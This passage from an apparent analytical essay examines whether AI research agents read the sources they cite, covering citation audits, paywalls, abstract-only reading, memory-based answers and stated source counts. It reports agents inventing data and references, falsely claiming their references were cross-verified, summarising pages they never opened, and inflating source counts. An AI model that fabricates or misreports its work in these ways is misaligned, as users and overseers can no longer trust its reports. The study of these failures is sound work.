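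GPT-5 may have received the text even though the link is dead. The link ended in a tracking code with OpenAI's name, which the researchers take as a sign that it came through OpenAI's search system. If so, the model may have received a snippet or a stored copy, like the copies that RESONEO later found ChatGPT using. But the researchers also write that the model produced the address from its training data, in which case it received nothing from the page during that conversation. A log would show which explanation is correct, but the answer and the dead link alone don't.

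The archive test would probably classify this link as stale rather than unread, since the site was public for some time. That is the correct, cautious choice for the lower bound, but it makes the test miss every model that cites a defunct page from memory.

*Verified Misguidance* reports that between 2.1% and 15.5% of links were unreachable in this way, depending on the model. Google's two models had the highest rates, 14.4% and 15.5%, while none of the other eight exceeded 5.0%. The researchers describe these links in one place as sources that were once real, and in another as addresses that were never reachable. A failed connection looks the same in both cases, so an archive lookup is useful despite its gaps.

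Google's systems stand out in both studies. Gemini sometimes cites proxy addresses, which could explain some of its agent's apparently invented links, because an expired proxy address would fail to load and have no archived copy. But Google's ordinary search models had a rate of only about 5% in the study by Rao and colleagues, so proxies are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Working links and unsupported claims

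An audit that looks only for dead links can find almost nothing wrong with newer models' reports. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models as research agents and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was about the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. The eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored 94% to 100% on links, 81% to 96% on topic and 39% to 77% on support.

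All of GPT-5.4's links worked, so counting invented links would give a lower bound of zero unread sources for that model. But only 48% of its citations passed the support test. The link test counted paywalls, blocks and timeouts as failures, so more of the cited pages may exist than the scores suggest.

A working link is weak evidence that the agent read the page, because a search result already supplies a real address. Checking that the page is on the right topic adds hardly anything, since an agent can usually choose a relevant page from its title and snippet. Onweller and colleagues also judged the topic from no more than the first 5,000 characters of the page.

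Developers can remove dead links without making an agent read more. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool that tests whether an address responds, normally without downloading the page, the share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A report from such an agent would do much better in a link audit, regardless of what the agent had read.

Testing whether a cited page supports a claim comes closest to testing whether the agent read the page, but the result can mislead. A page can support a claim that the agent took from the search snippet or the model remembered from training, and a claim can fail because the agent read the page but misreported it. The scoring rules cause further failures. When a citation stands at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the preceding sentences that have no citation, including any that the agent wrote from general knowledge. The judge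 also fails any claim it is uncertain about.

### Clues in the wording

Single passages sometimes reveal more than the averages. In another case from *Verified Misguidance*, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered a question about exercise after giving blood with a sentence nearly identical to one on a fitness company's blog, including a remark in brackets. The model almost certainly received that text, but it could have got it from a search result without opening any page.

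Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, described the layers of an image-recognition system and cited a programming tutorial for them. The details were right, but they come from the system's original 2016 paper and don't appear in the tutorial. Grok must have gotten them elsewhere, perhaps from training. It may still have opened the tutorial, so the mismatch doesn't prove that Grok never read it.

The third example shows how an auditor can go wrong. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The researchers searched the page for "99.4%", didn't find it, and classed the claim as fabricated. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, and

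$$1 - \frac{921{,}000}{146{,}600{,}000} \approx 99.4\%.$$

GPT-5 should have said that it had calculated the figure. Still, the match suggests that the model had the page's numbers and so had read at least some of the page. *Verified Misguidance* classes 24.5% of the citations it could evaluate as fabricated, and this case is a good reason not to treat that percentage as the share of citations to unread pages.

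### Fabrication in about 1,000 reports

Other auditors look at the whole report instead of its links. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025) created FINDER by having experts make the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench more demanding and adding 419 checklist items. They then developed DEFT, a classification of 14 kinds of failure, from about 1,000 reports by various research systems.

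Five language models drafted the failure labels, and human experts refined them over several rounds. The largest category, with 18.95% of all failures, is "strategic content fabrication", which covers invented methods, data and case histories that make a report look rigorous. The second largest, with 16.30%, is failure to gather enough outside information.

The 18.95% is a share of failures, not of reports. If 100 reports contained 200 failures, about 38 would be fabrications, and if they contained only 20, about four would be. A user therefore can't work out from the percentage alone how likely a report is to contain invented material.

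The paper's scores allow a rough conversion. The FINDER team sorted the failures into three groups (reasoning, retrieval and generation) and turned each system's number of errors $E$ on the 100 tasks into a score $S$ for each group:

$$S = 100\cos\left(\frac{E}{100}\cdot\frac{\pi}{2}\right), \qquad E = \frac{200}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{S}{100}\right).$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research scored 89.80 for generation, which corresponds to 29 errors on 100 tasks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 scored 20.28, or 87 errors. The generation group includes fabrication but also faults such as repetition and the wrong format, so these error counts are upper limits for fabrication.

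Across all systems and all three groups, the scores imply just under two failures per report. If 18.95% of those failures were fabrications, and no report had more than one, a little over a third of the reports would contain a fabrication. This is only a rough estimate, because the 18.95% share and the scores may not cover exactly the same reports.

The tasks probably raise the number. One requires interviews with five to eight industry experts, and another requires a research paper with methods, results and at least 30 peer-reviewed references. An agent that can only search the web can't interview anyone, so it has to admit that or make something up. Ordinary requests seldom put an agent in this position.

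### What the coders could and could not know

The paper's main example of fabrication is an essay by Kimi K2 on three investors. The essay said that the family fund of one of them, Duan Yongping, returned 30.2% a year and that he had bought $60 million of Apple shares within six weeks. The FINDER team reasoned that such figures are generally not public, so the model had probably invented them. That seems likely, but it is a judgement of plausibility. Checking a log could establish whether any page returned to the model contained the 30.2% figure.

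These judgements go wrong when the auditor's knowledge is out of date. In a sample analysis, an agent reported that two add-ons for a note-taking program had been withdrawn in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a coder, labelled the dates as invented because it took them to be in the future, but they were months in the past when the paper appeared in December 2025. The agent may still have been wrong, but Gemini's reason for rejecting the dates was not valid.

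Human experts and a model agreed well on how to classify failures, with scores of 0.74 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores cover only the three broad groups and two systems, so they don't show how reliably anyone can recognise fabrication in particular.

Other failure categories also include fabrication that covers for missing sources. One task asked for a review of 20 years of research on chemicals that protect carbon steel from corrosion, based on searches in scholarly databases. Perplexity Deep Research planned 13 sub-goals and 11 chapters, but it had no access to the databases. It kept to the plan and filled the chapters with material it generated itself. The FINDER team classifies this as "rigid planning strategy", which accounts for 5.60% of failures.

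Their account of this case draws on records of how the systems carried out the tasks, as well as the finished text. The coders describe Perplexity's agent as having recognised that it couldn't reach the data before it went on writing. Someone who read only the report might have noticed thin or doubtful chapters, but could not have known whether the agent had searched badly, misread what it found or never had the data.

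Some false statements about an agent's work can be detected without the logs. In a task on AI-based psychological counselling, the user asked for original research papers and ruled out reviews. The report listed 24 references and stated that all had been "cross-verified" and met the requirements. Several links were dead, including some to nonexistent entries in PubMed Central, a public archive of medical papers. Other references were reviews or commentaries. The FINDER team, who don't name the system, classified this as "verification mechanism failure", which makes up 8.72% of failures.

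Anyone can see that this assurance was false by looking up the references, without the log. The log would still show whether the agent had checked them badly or not at all. If the report had claimed only that the agent had read 24 real and suitable papers in full, an auditor would have needed the log to test that claim.

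## Paywalled articles and abstract-only records

An agent can write about an article even when the full text is behind a paywall. It may have read the abstract, the free opening paragraphs, another site's account of the article, or a free full copy found elsewhere. It may also rely on what the model learned about the article in training. These sources justify very different claims about the article.

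A free copy of a paywalled article is the best substitute because it usually contains the full text, though a preprint can differ from the journal version. Another site's account of the article can pass on mistakes. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, tested how AI models use Canadian journalism. Without web search, the models named no source in 82% of their answers about events from before their training ended. The Spokesman-Review's *Researchers document AI firms’ pilfering of news sites* wrongly gives the 82% figure for queries that involved web searches. An agent that relied on the newspaper would repeat this error and might still link to the audit.

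### A trial known only from its abstract

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent is writing about a drug trial and has received only this abstract: "We randomly assigned 412 adults with chronic migraine to the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Migraine days per month fell by 4.1 with the drug and by 2.6 with the placebo. The drug was well tolerated and may offer patients a new option."

| Topic | The abstract supports | The abstract does not support |
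|---|---|---|
| Main result | Migraine days fell by 1.5 a month more with the drug than with the placebo | Most patients benefited |
| Sample size | The researchers randomly assigned 412 adults | 412 adults completed the trial |
| Exclusions | The participants were adults with chronic migraine | The trial excluded people with heart disease |
| Side effects | The researchers describe the drug as well tolerated | Side effects were no more common than with the placebo |
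| Limitations | The treatment lasted 12 weeks | The researchers acknowledge that 12 weeks is short |

The agent could still point out that 12 weeks is short, as long as it presents this as its own criticism. Some real abstracts also list dropouts or the most common side effects, so the agent has to check each statement against the abstract it received rather than rely on what abstracts usually contain. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of how well agents find papers that inspire new research, notes that an abstract gives the main result but often omits other critical details.

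Even a statement that the abstract supports can be too strong. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, gave full articles to an open-weight OpenAI model and had it rate the strength of each article's main claim in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion. These ratings depend on how well the model judges the strength of a claim. But if the pattern is real, an agent can summarise an abstract accurately and still sound more certain than the researchers do in their discussion.

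### Abstracts compared with full texts

Having the full text does not always improve a model's work. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), the best models usually did better with full articles, and DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8% in accuracy. Most of the weakest models did better with abstracts alone, by as much as 24.8%, apparently because they handled the longer texts poorly. Newer models handle long documents better, so the drop in accuracy from using full text may now be smaller.

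*Abstracts or full text?* (2026) compared abstracts with full text as sources for AI-written summaries that explain biomedical research to lay readers. Summaries written from abstracts scored higher overall, and the models produced them about five times faster.

*Affinage* (2026), which describes a system that summarises what individual genes do, also found little benefit from reading full texts. The system extracted 1,075 findings about 76 genes from full texts, 16.2% more than the 925 it extracted from abstracts. But a model that compared the resulting summaries rated the full-text version better 20 times and the abstract version better 24 times, with 33 ties. Reading the full texts also used about fifteen times as many tokens.

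These tasks mostly reward getting the main finding right, and abstracts provide that. A lay summary, for example, doesn't need to list a trial's exclusion criteria. The results are good evidence that an agent can write a useful overview from abstracts, but they don't justify describing methods it never received. *Affinage* acknowledges that its system has no access to details found only in a paper's methods, results or supplement.

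They also argue that working from abstracts limits how much the system finds but doesn't make its claims less accurate, because their evaluation marks any claim that goes beyond the collected text as unsupported. A check like this would catch an invented exclusion criterion but not an exaggeration already in the abstract, which is the problem Thelwall describes.

*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) reports that models generally give journal articles higher quality scores when they have the full text, although earlier research found that these scores are no more accurate. One explanation it offers is that models can't properly assess complex methods and take long descriptions of them as a sign of quality.

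Some tests of "reading papers" require very little reading. *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"* (Challener and O'Horo, 2026) criticises a trial in which OpenAI's o3 extracted information from articles on infectious diseases. The original researchers had described the extraction as perfect, but o3 received only the first 10,000 characters of each article and could have filled in every field from the abstract. No field required an effect size or the number of patients behind it. In *ScholarCatalyst*, agents can choose to read more than the abstract, but each read stops at 12,000 characters, about 41% of a typical paper's body. An agent's log might record such a call as reading the full paper.

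### How much of the literature an agent can reach

*Affinage* looked for the full text of every paper its system cited for 100 genes. Searches of PubMed Central, Europe PMC and Unpaywall, which provide or locate free copies, retrieved about 46% of them. An agent that relied on the same services would have had to describe more than half of these papers from their abstracts or other sources.

This download figure covers one project in one field. In the test of seven research agents on a heart-muscle protein, 37% of the real papers they cited were closed or paywalled, which would leave a larger share open. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on successful downloads and the second on access restrictions. There seems to be no good estimate for scholarly literature as a whole.

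*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* notes that many systems for answering scientific questions use only abstracts because of publishers' licences. It also cites a US requirement, starting in 2025, that all federally funded research be free to read. The requirement should help agents read new American papers, but will probably help less with older ones.

### Paywalled news and text that gets through

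Bridgman and Owen have the most direct evidence on news. They chose 140 articles from February 2026, 20 from each of seven Canadian outlets (three free and four paywalled). They asked inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI a general question about each article's topic, without naming the outlet. All the articles were newer than the models' training data, so the models had to find the reporting through web search. Another model then judged whether each answer covered the article's distinctive reporting, such as specific events, named people and key findings.

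The answers covered distinctive reporting from 64% of the paywalled content and 70% of the free content. With 320 answers for paywalled content and 240 for free, this difference could easily be due to chance. The paywalls evidently did little to keep this reporting out of the answers.

The models may not have had the paywalled articles. Most of the answers that counted as covering the reporting paraphrased only part of it. Across all 560 answers, 7.9% closely paraphrased the article and 1.6% reproduced it word for word. Bridgman and Owen think the models usually found the same story elsewhere, since news agencies, aggregators and other outlets repeat it. In one of their manual checks, Claude found facts that the Toronto Star had reported about a cancelled condominium project but credited them to Toronto Life, a free source.

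Of the answers that covered distinctive reporting, 51% diverged from the original article in some way. Bridgman and Owen caution that this isn't an error rate, because an answer may accurately combine several other reports. But an agent that cites the paywalled article for such an answer can be citing the wrong source, even if every fact is correct.

In other cases, the models do seem to have had the text. Logs from some of the companies' developer interfaces contained citations of paywalled addresses, including articles from a specialist outlet with a strict paywall, along with long word-for-word passages. The models can't have memorised articles published after their training, so the text must have reached them through search. Bridgman and Owen can't tell whether it came through the paywall, from a stored copy or from another free site. A subscription notice at a cited address therefore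 doesn't prove that the agent never read the article.

An AI company may also have permission to use the text. Licensing deals typically give it direct access to a publisher's articles, according to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a March 2025 report by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer. It correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner had a deal with OpenAI.

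The free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from paywalled National Geographic articles, although the publisher had instructed Perplexity's crawler not to access its site and had no agreement with the company. CJR suspects that Perplexity ignored the instruction, but acknowledges that the information could have come from public pages that mention the articles. Identifying an article also takes less access than summarising it, since one public page that quotes a sentence from the excerpt may be enough. These tools are now more than a year and a half old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current products.

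### Answers from memory

A model can also describe a source it can't open by drawing on what it learned in training. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology, the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and elsewhere measured how much search agents depend on memory. They tested models without any tools on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions meant to require long web searches. MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, so its rate for a single attempt would be lower. Across six models and four sets of questions, the average was 38.9%.

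The researchers then gave the models a search tool and a fixed collection of documents, but removed every document that supported a correct answer. The average score fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with this search. The researchers conclude that the models use search mainly to confirm what they already believe, and get lost when they find no confirmation. Part of the drop may instead come from agents that suspected the right answer but declined to give it because they found no evidence for it, as a careful research agent should.

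The agents' search records further support the researchers' explanation. For more than half of the queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. When a search returned a document supporting the answer, the agent used that evidence in its next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time, depending on the model. Some agents may have used the evidence later, so these figures are probably a little low. But an agent can evidently receive a source and still answer from memory, and a log of opened pages would not show this.

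To rule out answers from memory, the researchers had people write 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, far below their BrowseComp results. Human searchers solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old ones, so the new questions don't seem to be inherently harder. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) describes a similar test with 800 questions, which an automated system replaces as they become too well known.

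*LiveBrowseComp* also shows how relying on an abstract can go wrong. According to its abstract, the models' scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower on the new questions. The individual scores in the paper show drops of about 14 to 36 points, and two of the eleven models lost fewer than 25. An agent that had only the abstract could not notice this discrepancy.

A model's memory is especially unreliable for events after its training. Bridgman and Owen asked models without web search about such events. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini stated that the Bank of Canada had held interest rates in June 2024, when it had cut them. It also described a water crisis in Calgary, which began with a burst main, as a flash flood. It gave substantive answers for 72% of the stories from after its training, and 69% of those answers were inaccurate, so it gave a substantive but wrong answer for about half of those stories.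 Claude Haiku 4.5 gave substantive answers for only 7% of such stories. OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.2 did so for 24%, which suggests that the problem is worse in cheaper models.

### Why a correct description does not prove reading

A correct description is evidence of reading only to the extent that the agent would have been less likely to write it without opening the source. Let $p$ be the share of cited sources the agent opens, $a$ the probability that it describes an opened source correctly, and $b$ the probability that it describes an unopened one correctly. Then

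$$P(\text{opened} \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}.$$

Suppose an agent opens a quarter of its sources and describes 90% of those correctly. If it also describes 60% of the unopened ones correctly, from abstracts, news reports and memory, then

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.9}{0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.6} = 33\%.$$

A correct description would thus raise the probability that the agent opened the source from 25% to only 33%. A correct detail that is recent, obscure and found only in the full text would raise it to 94%, if the agent could get such a detail right 2% of the time without opening the source.

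These probabilities are invented, but they show which details an auditor should check. Correctly stating the main result of a famous trial is almost no evidence that the agent read the paywalled article, because a model may know the result from hundreds of other texts. An unusual exclusion criterion from a paper published last month is much better evidence, if no free copy, search result or news report contains it. Even then, it shows only that the agent received that passage, not the rest of the paper.

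### How many human authors read what they cite

Researchers cite unread papers too. The best-known estimate of how often this happens comes from *Read before you cite!* (2002), in which Simkin and Roychowdhury studied misprints in citations of a famous physics paper. If two authors give the same wrong page number, the second probably copied it from the first or from another list of references. Of roughly 4,300 citations, 196 had misprints, but there were only 45 distinct misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times.

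They assumed that the author who introduced a misprint had consulted the original and that everyone who repeated it had copied. With $D$ distinct misprints and $T$ misprinted citations in total, the share of readers $R$ is roughly

$$R \approx \frac{D}{T} = \frac{45}{196} \approx 23\%.$$

Authors can also make a new mistake while copying, so this is too generous. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore modelled how misprints spread. In the model, each new author finds the paper in an earlier list of references, consults the original with probability $R$ or copies the reference otherwise, and sometimes adds a new misprint. With $N$ citations, this gives

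$$R = \frac{D}{T}\cdot\frac{N-T}{N-D} = \frac{45}{196}\cdot\frac{4{,}104}{4{,}255} \approx 22\%.$$

The first citations probably had no misprints, and a further correction for this lowers the result to 17%. They therefore estimate about 20%.

The abstract states that only about 20% of citers "read the original", but a footnote defines a reader as anyone who at least consulted a trusted source, such as the paper itself or a reliable database, when writing the reference. Someone who took the page number from a database and never opened the paper therefore counts as a reader. Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard* repeats the 20% figure without that definition, as the share who had "actually read the original text".

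Simkin and Roychowdhury examined twelve well-known physics papers in a follow-up, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, and concluded that authors copy 70% to 90% of citations from other papers. Their estimates of the share of citing authors who had read the cited paper ranged from 10% to 58%, depending on the paper and the method.

The most serious objection is that copying a reference doesn't show that the author left the paper unread. Princeton CITP's *Sloppy Science* points out that a scientist can read a paper one day and look up its citation details elsewhere on another. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit in the follow-up that they can't rigorously prove that people who copy a reference haven't read the paper, but they consider it the simplest explanation. This reply is weak because copying saves time whether or not the author has read the paper. Their method measures how authors compile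 references much better than it measures what they read.

Garfield (2007), who founded the citation index that supplied the data, made the same point but also criticised the data. The index groups variants of a reference together, so authors who wrote it differently can appear to share a misprint. Simkin and Roychowdhury had compared 88 misprinted entries with the original articles and found that the author had made the error in 72 of them. The other 16 citations were correct in the articles, and the index had introduced the error.

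Other critics argued that authors could make the same slip by chance. Simkin and Roychowdhury answer that even if one misprint in fifty took the same form, that form should have appeared about four times, not 78. Some repeats came from papers that shared an author, and adjusting for these raises the simple estimate from 23% to 29%. The estimate also depends heavily on the most common misprint. Excluding it would leave 44 distinct misprints among 118, or 37%. The statistician Quentin Burrell objected that the original work contained arithmetic mistakes and that copying was not the only possible explanation. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2003) reported that a physicist who had studied citations considered 20% too low and put the share at 50%.

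Surveys ask authors directly about their reading, though people may not admit to carelessness. *Literature practices* (Klitzing, Hoekstra and Strijbos, 2019) surveyed 112 researchers, and its abstract reports that "a high percentage" took shortcuts such as selective reading and citing works through other works. According to Mindwise, more than three quarters admitted to having read only parts of papers they cited. In a much larger survey, *Status drives how we cite* (2020), 9,380 authors answered questions about 17,154 of their citations, and 54% of the cited works had influenced them little or not at all. Respondents read highly cited papers more closely. Simkin and Roychowdhury could study only famous papers, because others have too few misprints, so careful reading may be rarer for ordinary papers than their results suggest.

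Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate of 20% measures something different from the open rates of GPT-5.6 Luna (14%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (25%), though the figures are similar. Their model counts scientists as non-readers if they copy a reference today, even if they read the paper ten years ago. Their method relies on misprints to detect copying, so it would miss an agent that copied a correct address from a search result without opening the page.

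## User reports and stated numbers of sources

A website's owner can sometimes tell, without seeing the tool log, that an agent hasn't read a page, because the owner knows what the page contains and whether it loads. *An Epistemic Failure* (Tow, 2026) describes such a case. Rob Tow runs TauZero, an online archive of decades of essays, inventions and research. In October 2026, ChatGPT told him that some of the archive's pages were inaccessible.

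### Two pages out of 187

Tow had just built a chatbot that draws on 187 documents from the site. He asked ChatGPT to examine them and propose questions that the chatbot could suggest to visitors. ChatGPT retrieved some of the pages but repeatedly said it could not access others. It speculated that the site blocked crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) or that the server restricted access. It then gave footnoted advice that also covered the documents it had failed to open.

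Tow asked Anthropic's Claude, which could work directly in his development environment, to request all 187 pages over an ordinary connection without logging in. Every page returned the success code 200, and its text matched the copy in the chatbot's collection. After Tow challenged ChatGPT several times, it found one of the disputed documents through a different part of its search system.

ChatGPT disclosed that it had failed to open some pages, but it wrongly presented the failure as a fact about Tow's server. To report the failure honestly, it needed to write that its tool couldn't open two pages and that the cause was unknown. Because of the mistaken claim, a site owner could spend hours looking for a block that doesn't exist.

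It is harder to tell whether the advice contained fabrication, because ChatGPT could have based a sensible question on a document's title or a search snippet. Checking this would require ChatGPT's tool log.

### What the server could establish

The only access rule on Tow's server returns "403 forbidden" to a list of crawlers, which it recognises by the names they send with their requests. Claude tested the rule on both disputed addresses and on another page for comparison. The listed crawlers got a 403 on all three pages, and requests under the names OpenAI's fetcher uses got a 200. The rule therefore can't explain why ChatGPT failed on two pages and read others.

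The test can't show what happened to ChatGPT's requests, because Claude made its requests later and presumably from a different network. A brief interruption, or a limit imposed somewhere between OpenAI and the server, could have blocked ChatGPT's requests without affecting Claude's. Tow infers that the fault lay in OpenAI's retrieval system, though he acknowledges that he can't identify it. He is probably right, since a brief interruption would be unlikely to keep affecting the same pages.

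A finding by RESONEO suggests one way this could happen. ChatGPT searches an index of snippets by keyword, and looks up whole pages by exact address in a separate store. Different robots update the two, and some pages in the index were missing from the store. ChatGPT could therefore find a page in a search and still fail to open it. This would fit Tow's experience, but it is a guess that this happened with his two pages.

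The server's access log could help locate the fault. If it showed that OpenAI's fetcher had requested a disputed page and the server had returned a 200 (success) status, the fault would have to lie in the transmission back to OpenAI or at OpenAI itself. A missing request would be less informative, because ChatGPT's tool might have failed before contacting the site or might have used only OpenAI's stored copies.

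### Other reports of failed browsing

Tow asked ChatGPT to search for similar incidents, and his essay cites two reports from other users. The older is a May 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *ChatGPT Browsing Tool Returns False 500 Errors on Valid URLs*. A user shared an article about recognising AI-written social media posts, and ChatGPT opened and analysed it. Twenty minutes later, the user asked a follow-up question and ChatGPT's browsing tool returned a 500 server error, though the article still loaded in ordinary browsers.

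The user complained that ChatGPT "acts blind but pretends informed" and guessed that the cause was time limits, a faulty relay or a cap on requests. The full error message, "Error calling browse service: 500", placed the problem in OpenAI's browsing service, and only someone who overlooked the words "browse service" would blame the website. The user also asked OpenAI to let ChatGPT fall back on a recently opened copy. RESONEO's experiments showed that ChatGPT was reusing stored copies in this way by July 2026.

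A site operator filed the newer report on 14 October 2026 as an issue in the public code repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Tow, OpenAI's retrieval tool read one of the operator's pages but failed when the same address had a tracking code at the end. Both addresses returned a 200 status code to a direct request, with the same 16,662 characters of visible text. Two variants of an address in OpenAI's own documentation also gave different results, and one returned the message "Cache miss".

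For some failures, the operator found no matching request in the server logs he had. He did not conclude that no request had arrived, and he named no cause. He asked OpenAI for a record of each attempt that would show whether the failure came from a decision based on stored copies or from a live request that failed on the way. No one had answered the issue when Tow wrote about it.

RESONEO's work may also explain this. ChatGPT files its stored pages by address, so an address with a tracking code might count as a separate page with no stored copy.

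Codex produced the same message in independent tests of how agents retrieve web pages. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Codex's Web Search Behavior, GPT-interpreted* describes tests in which agents reported a "Cache Miss" for a file on the code-hosting site GitHub in every run that tried to open it. A further test ruled out a general block on GitHub.

Tow also cites RESONEO's figures, in which ChatGPT cites results without a snippet more often than results with one, and concludes that ChatGPT prefers to cite what it knows least about. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because many results without a snippet are local businesses, for which ChatGPT's instant mode gets its answer from a map.

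In another forum thread, *OpenAI Blocking ChatGPT from accessing public posts on the OpenAI Dev Board*, a user reports that GPT-4o claimed OpenAI was blocking it from OpenAI's own forum. Someone replied that the logs showed ChatGPT's bot reading the forum, and suspected a hallucination. The user answered that ChatGPT sometimes reported a 500 error while the forum loaded normally in a browser. Both could be right, since a bot that can usually read the forum may still fail on some requests.

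In Tow's case, ChatGPT reported a block that didn't exist. The opposite mistake, describing a page it couldn't open, is older. Willison (2023), a software developer, warned that ChatGPT appeared to read web pages when given their addresses, although it had no internet access at the time. Given the address of a Microsoft page listing processors, for example, it produced a list of processors. A year later, ChatGPT could browse, but the problem remained. Willison's *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* describes how an editor at The Verge gave ChatGPT the address of an article he had written and received an entirely invented summary. ChatGPT did not disclose that The Verge had told its robot not to visit the site.

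Some users report that ChatGPT claimed to have done research it hadn't done. In *Major ChatGPT Flaw*, a user asked it to search the web for the exact version behind OpenAI's model GPT-4.5, then accused it of faking the search and inventing documentation pages. In *Hallucinated URLs + Fake Article Titles in Web Mode Despite Verification Requests*, a user told GPT-4o to verify every link but reported receiving links to missing or unrelated pages and titles of articles that didn't appear in Google searches. Readers would need ChatGPT's log to establish that it never ran a search.

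### What "120 sources" can mean

Agents and the products built around them often state how many sources a report draws on. The number can come from almost any stage of the work, so it may not show how much the agent read, though readers may take it that way.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent runs 12 searches on shift work and health, and each returns ten results. Its report begins "Based on 120 sources". The log and the finished report support these counts:

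| What is counted | Number | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | 120 | A page counts again each time a search returns it |
| Different addresses | 84 | Exact repeats removed |
| Different pages | 78 | Variants of the same address merged |
| Pages listed beside the report | 60 | The product leaves some results out |
| Citations in the text | 46 | A page counts each time the report cites it |
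| Different pages cited | 24 | Repeated citations removed |
| Fetch calls | 15 | Includes three failures and two repeat visits |
| Different pages opened | 10 | Eight of them appear among the 24 cited pages |
| Full texts received | 6 | Of the other four, two stopped at a paywall, one was an abstract and one broke off |

"The searches returned 120 results" would be true, but "I read 120 sources" would overstate the number of full texts read by a factor of 20. "Based on 120 sources" could mean either, and most readers would probably take it to mean that the agent read all 120. Nobody could work out this report's open rate, which is 8/24 (33%), from the stated number.

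Removing duplicates reduces the total from 120 to 78, but 78 may still overstate how many independent sources agree. If five of the 78 pages carry the same news-agency story, the agent found only 74 different texts.

A more useful statement would give the number of different sources at each access level, for example "6 in full, 4 in part, the rest from search results".

### How companies describe their source lists

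According to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation for developers, the list of what the model "consulted" includes the retrieved addresses and live feeds for sports, weather and finance, which aren't web pages. OpenAI logs opened pages separately, but only for its reasoning models.

The Sources button in ChatGPT shows "cited sources and other relevant links", according to OpenAI's help pages, so a listed link may not have contributed to the answer. For research reports, OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* mentions a "sources used" section and an activity history that shows how the work progressed. OpenAI doesn't define "used" there, so a reader can't tell whether the section lists only pages the agent opened.

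One user's report suggests that the list of sources can include irrelevant material. In *Deep Research sourcing unrelated random Ads*, the user asked the agent to work only from files in a Google Drive folder, but the Sources panel listed unrelated outside websites. The panel alone doesn't show whether the agent opened those sites or only received them in search results.

A January 2026 version of Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* says that a report usually takes five to ten minutes because Gemini "analyzes many sources", but doesn't define a source. Elsewhere, Google promises that "every source is linked as a citation in the report". Taken literally, this would make the number of sources equal to the number of cited pages, but it doesn't show how many Gemini opened.

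Even a count of the addresses an agent tried to read can include pages it failed to retrieve. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Platform Comparisons* describes a Google developer tool that accepts up to 20 addresses per request. If the tool can't retrieve one, it records an error for that address and still completes the request, so a count based on the request would include the failed page.

Perplexity's interface has a panel labelled "Reviewed sources". AI Design Patterns, a site that examines the design of AI products, describes it as a list of every reference used. To most people, "reviewed" suggests closer reading than "retrieved", so the label could mislead them if the panel includes pages that Perplexity retrieved only as snippets. Developers using Anthropic's API can count Claude's successful fetches but can't see how much text the encrypted search results contained.

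App developers, like readers, have difficulty telling which pages a retrieval tool visited. In *How Can I Log or Display Exact URLs Accessed by Retrieval Tools*, one developer asks OpenAI for a list of those pages, because a cited address may only have appeared in the search results.

These numbers also change when a company changes its product. Searchable, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, gave ChatGPT the same prompts before and after an update on 8 August 2026. The average number of pages shown as consulted rose from 11.58 to 22.54 per answer, while inline citations rose from 0.49 to 0.82. ChatGPT listed about 24 pages for every citation before the update and about 27 afterwards. Searchable describes part of this change as a gain in "reading", but a longer list doesn't show that ChatGPT opened more pages.

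### Stated counts compared with citations

Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, ChatGPT-interpreted* compares some of the source counts stated by a small OpenAI search model with the sources it cited. The model answered eight test prompts three times each and described what it had retrieved. One answer reported "10 sources" but cited one. Another reported "12 distinct sources" but cited only a YouTube video.

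The tester concludes that the model often overstates its sources. This may be right, but the comparison can't prove it because the interface did not list the retrieved addresses. The model might have received 12 search results and cited only one. The same tester's comparison of platforms gives a stable count of 12 raw sources for OpenAI's web search. The claim of 12 sources could therefore be accurate as a count of results and still mislead anyone who took it to mean that the model had read 12 texts.

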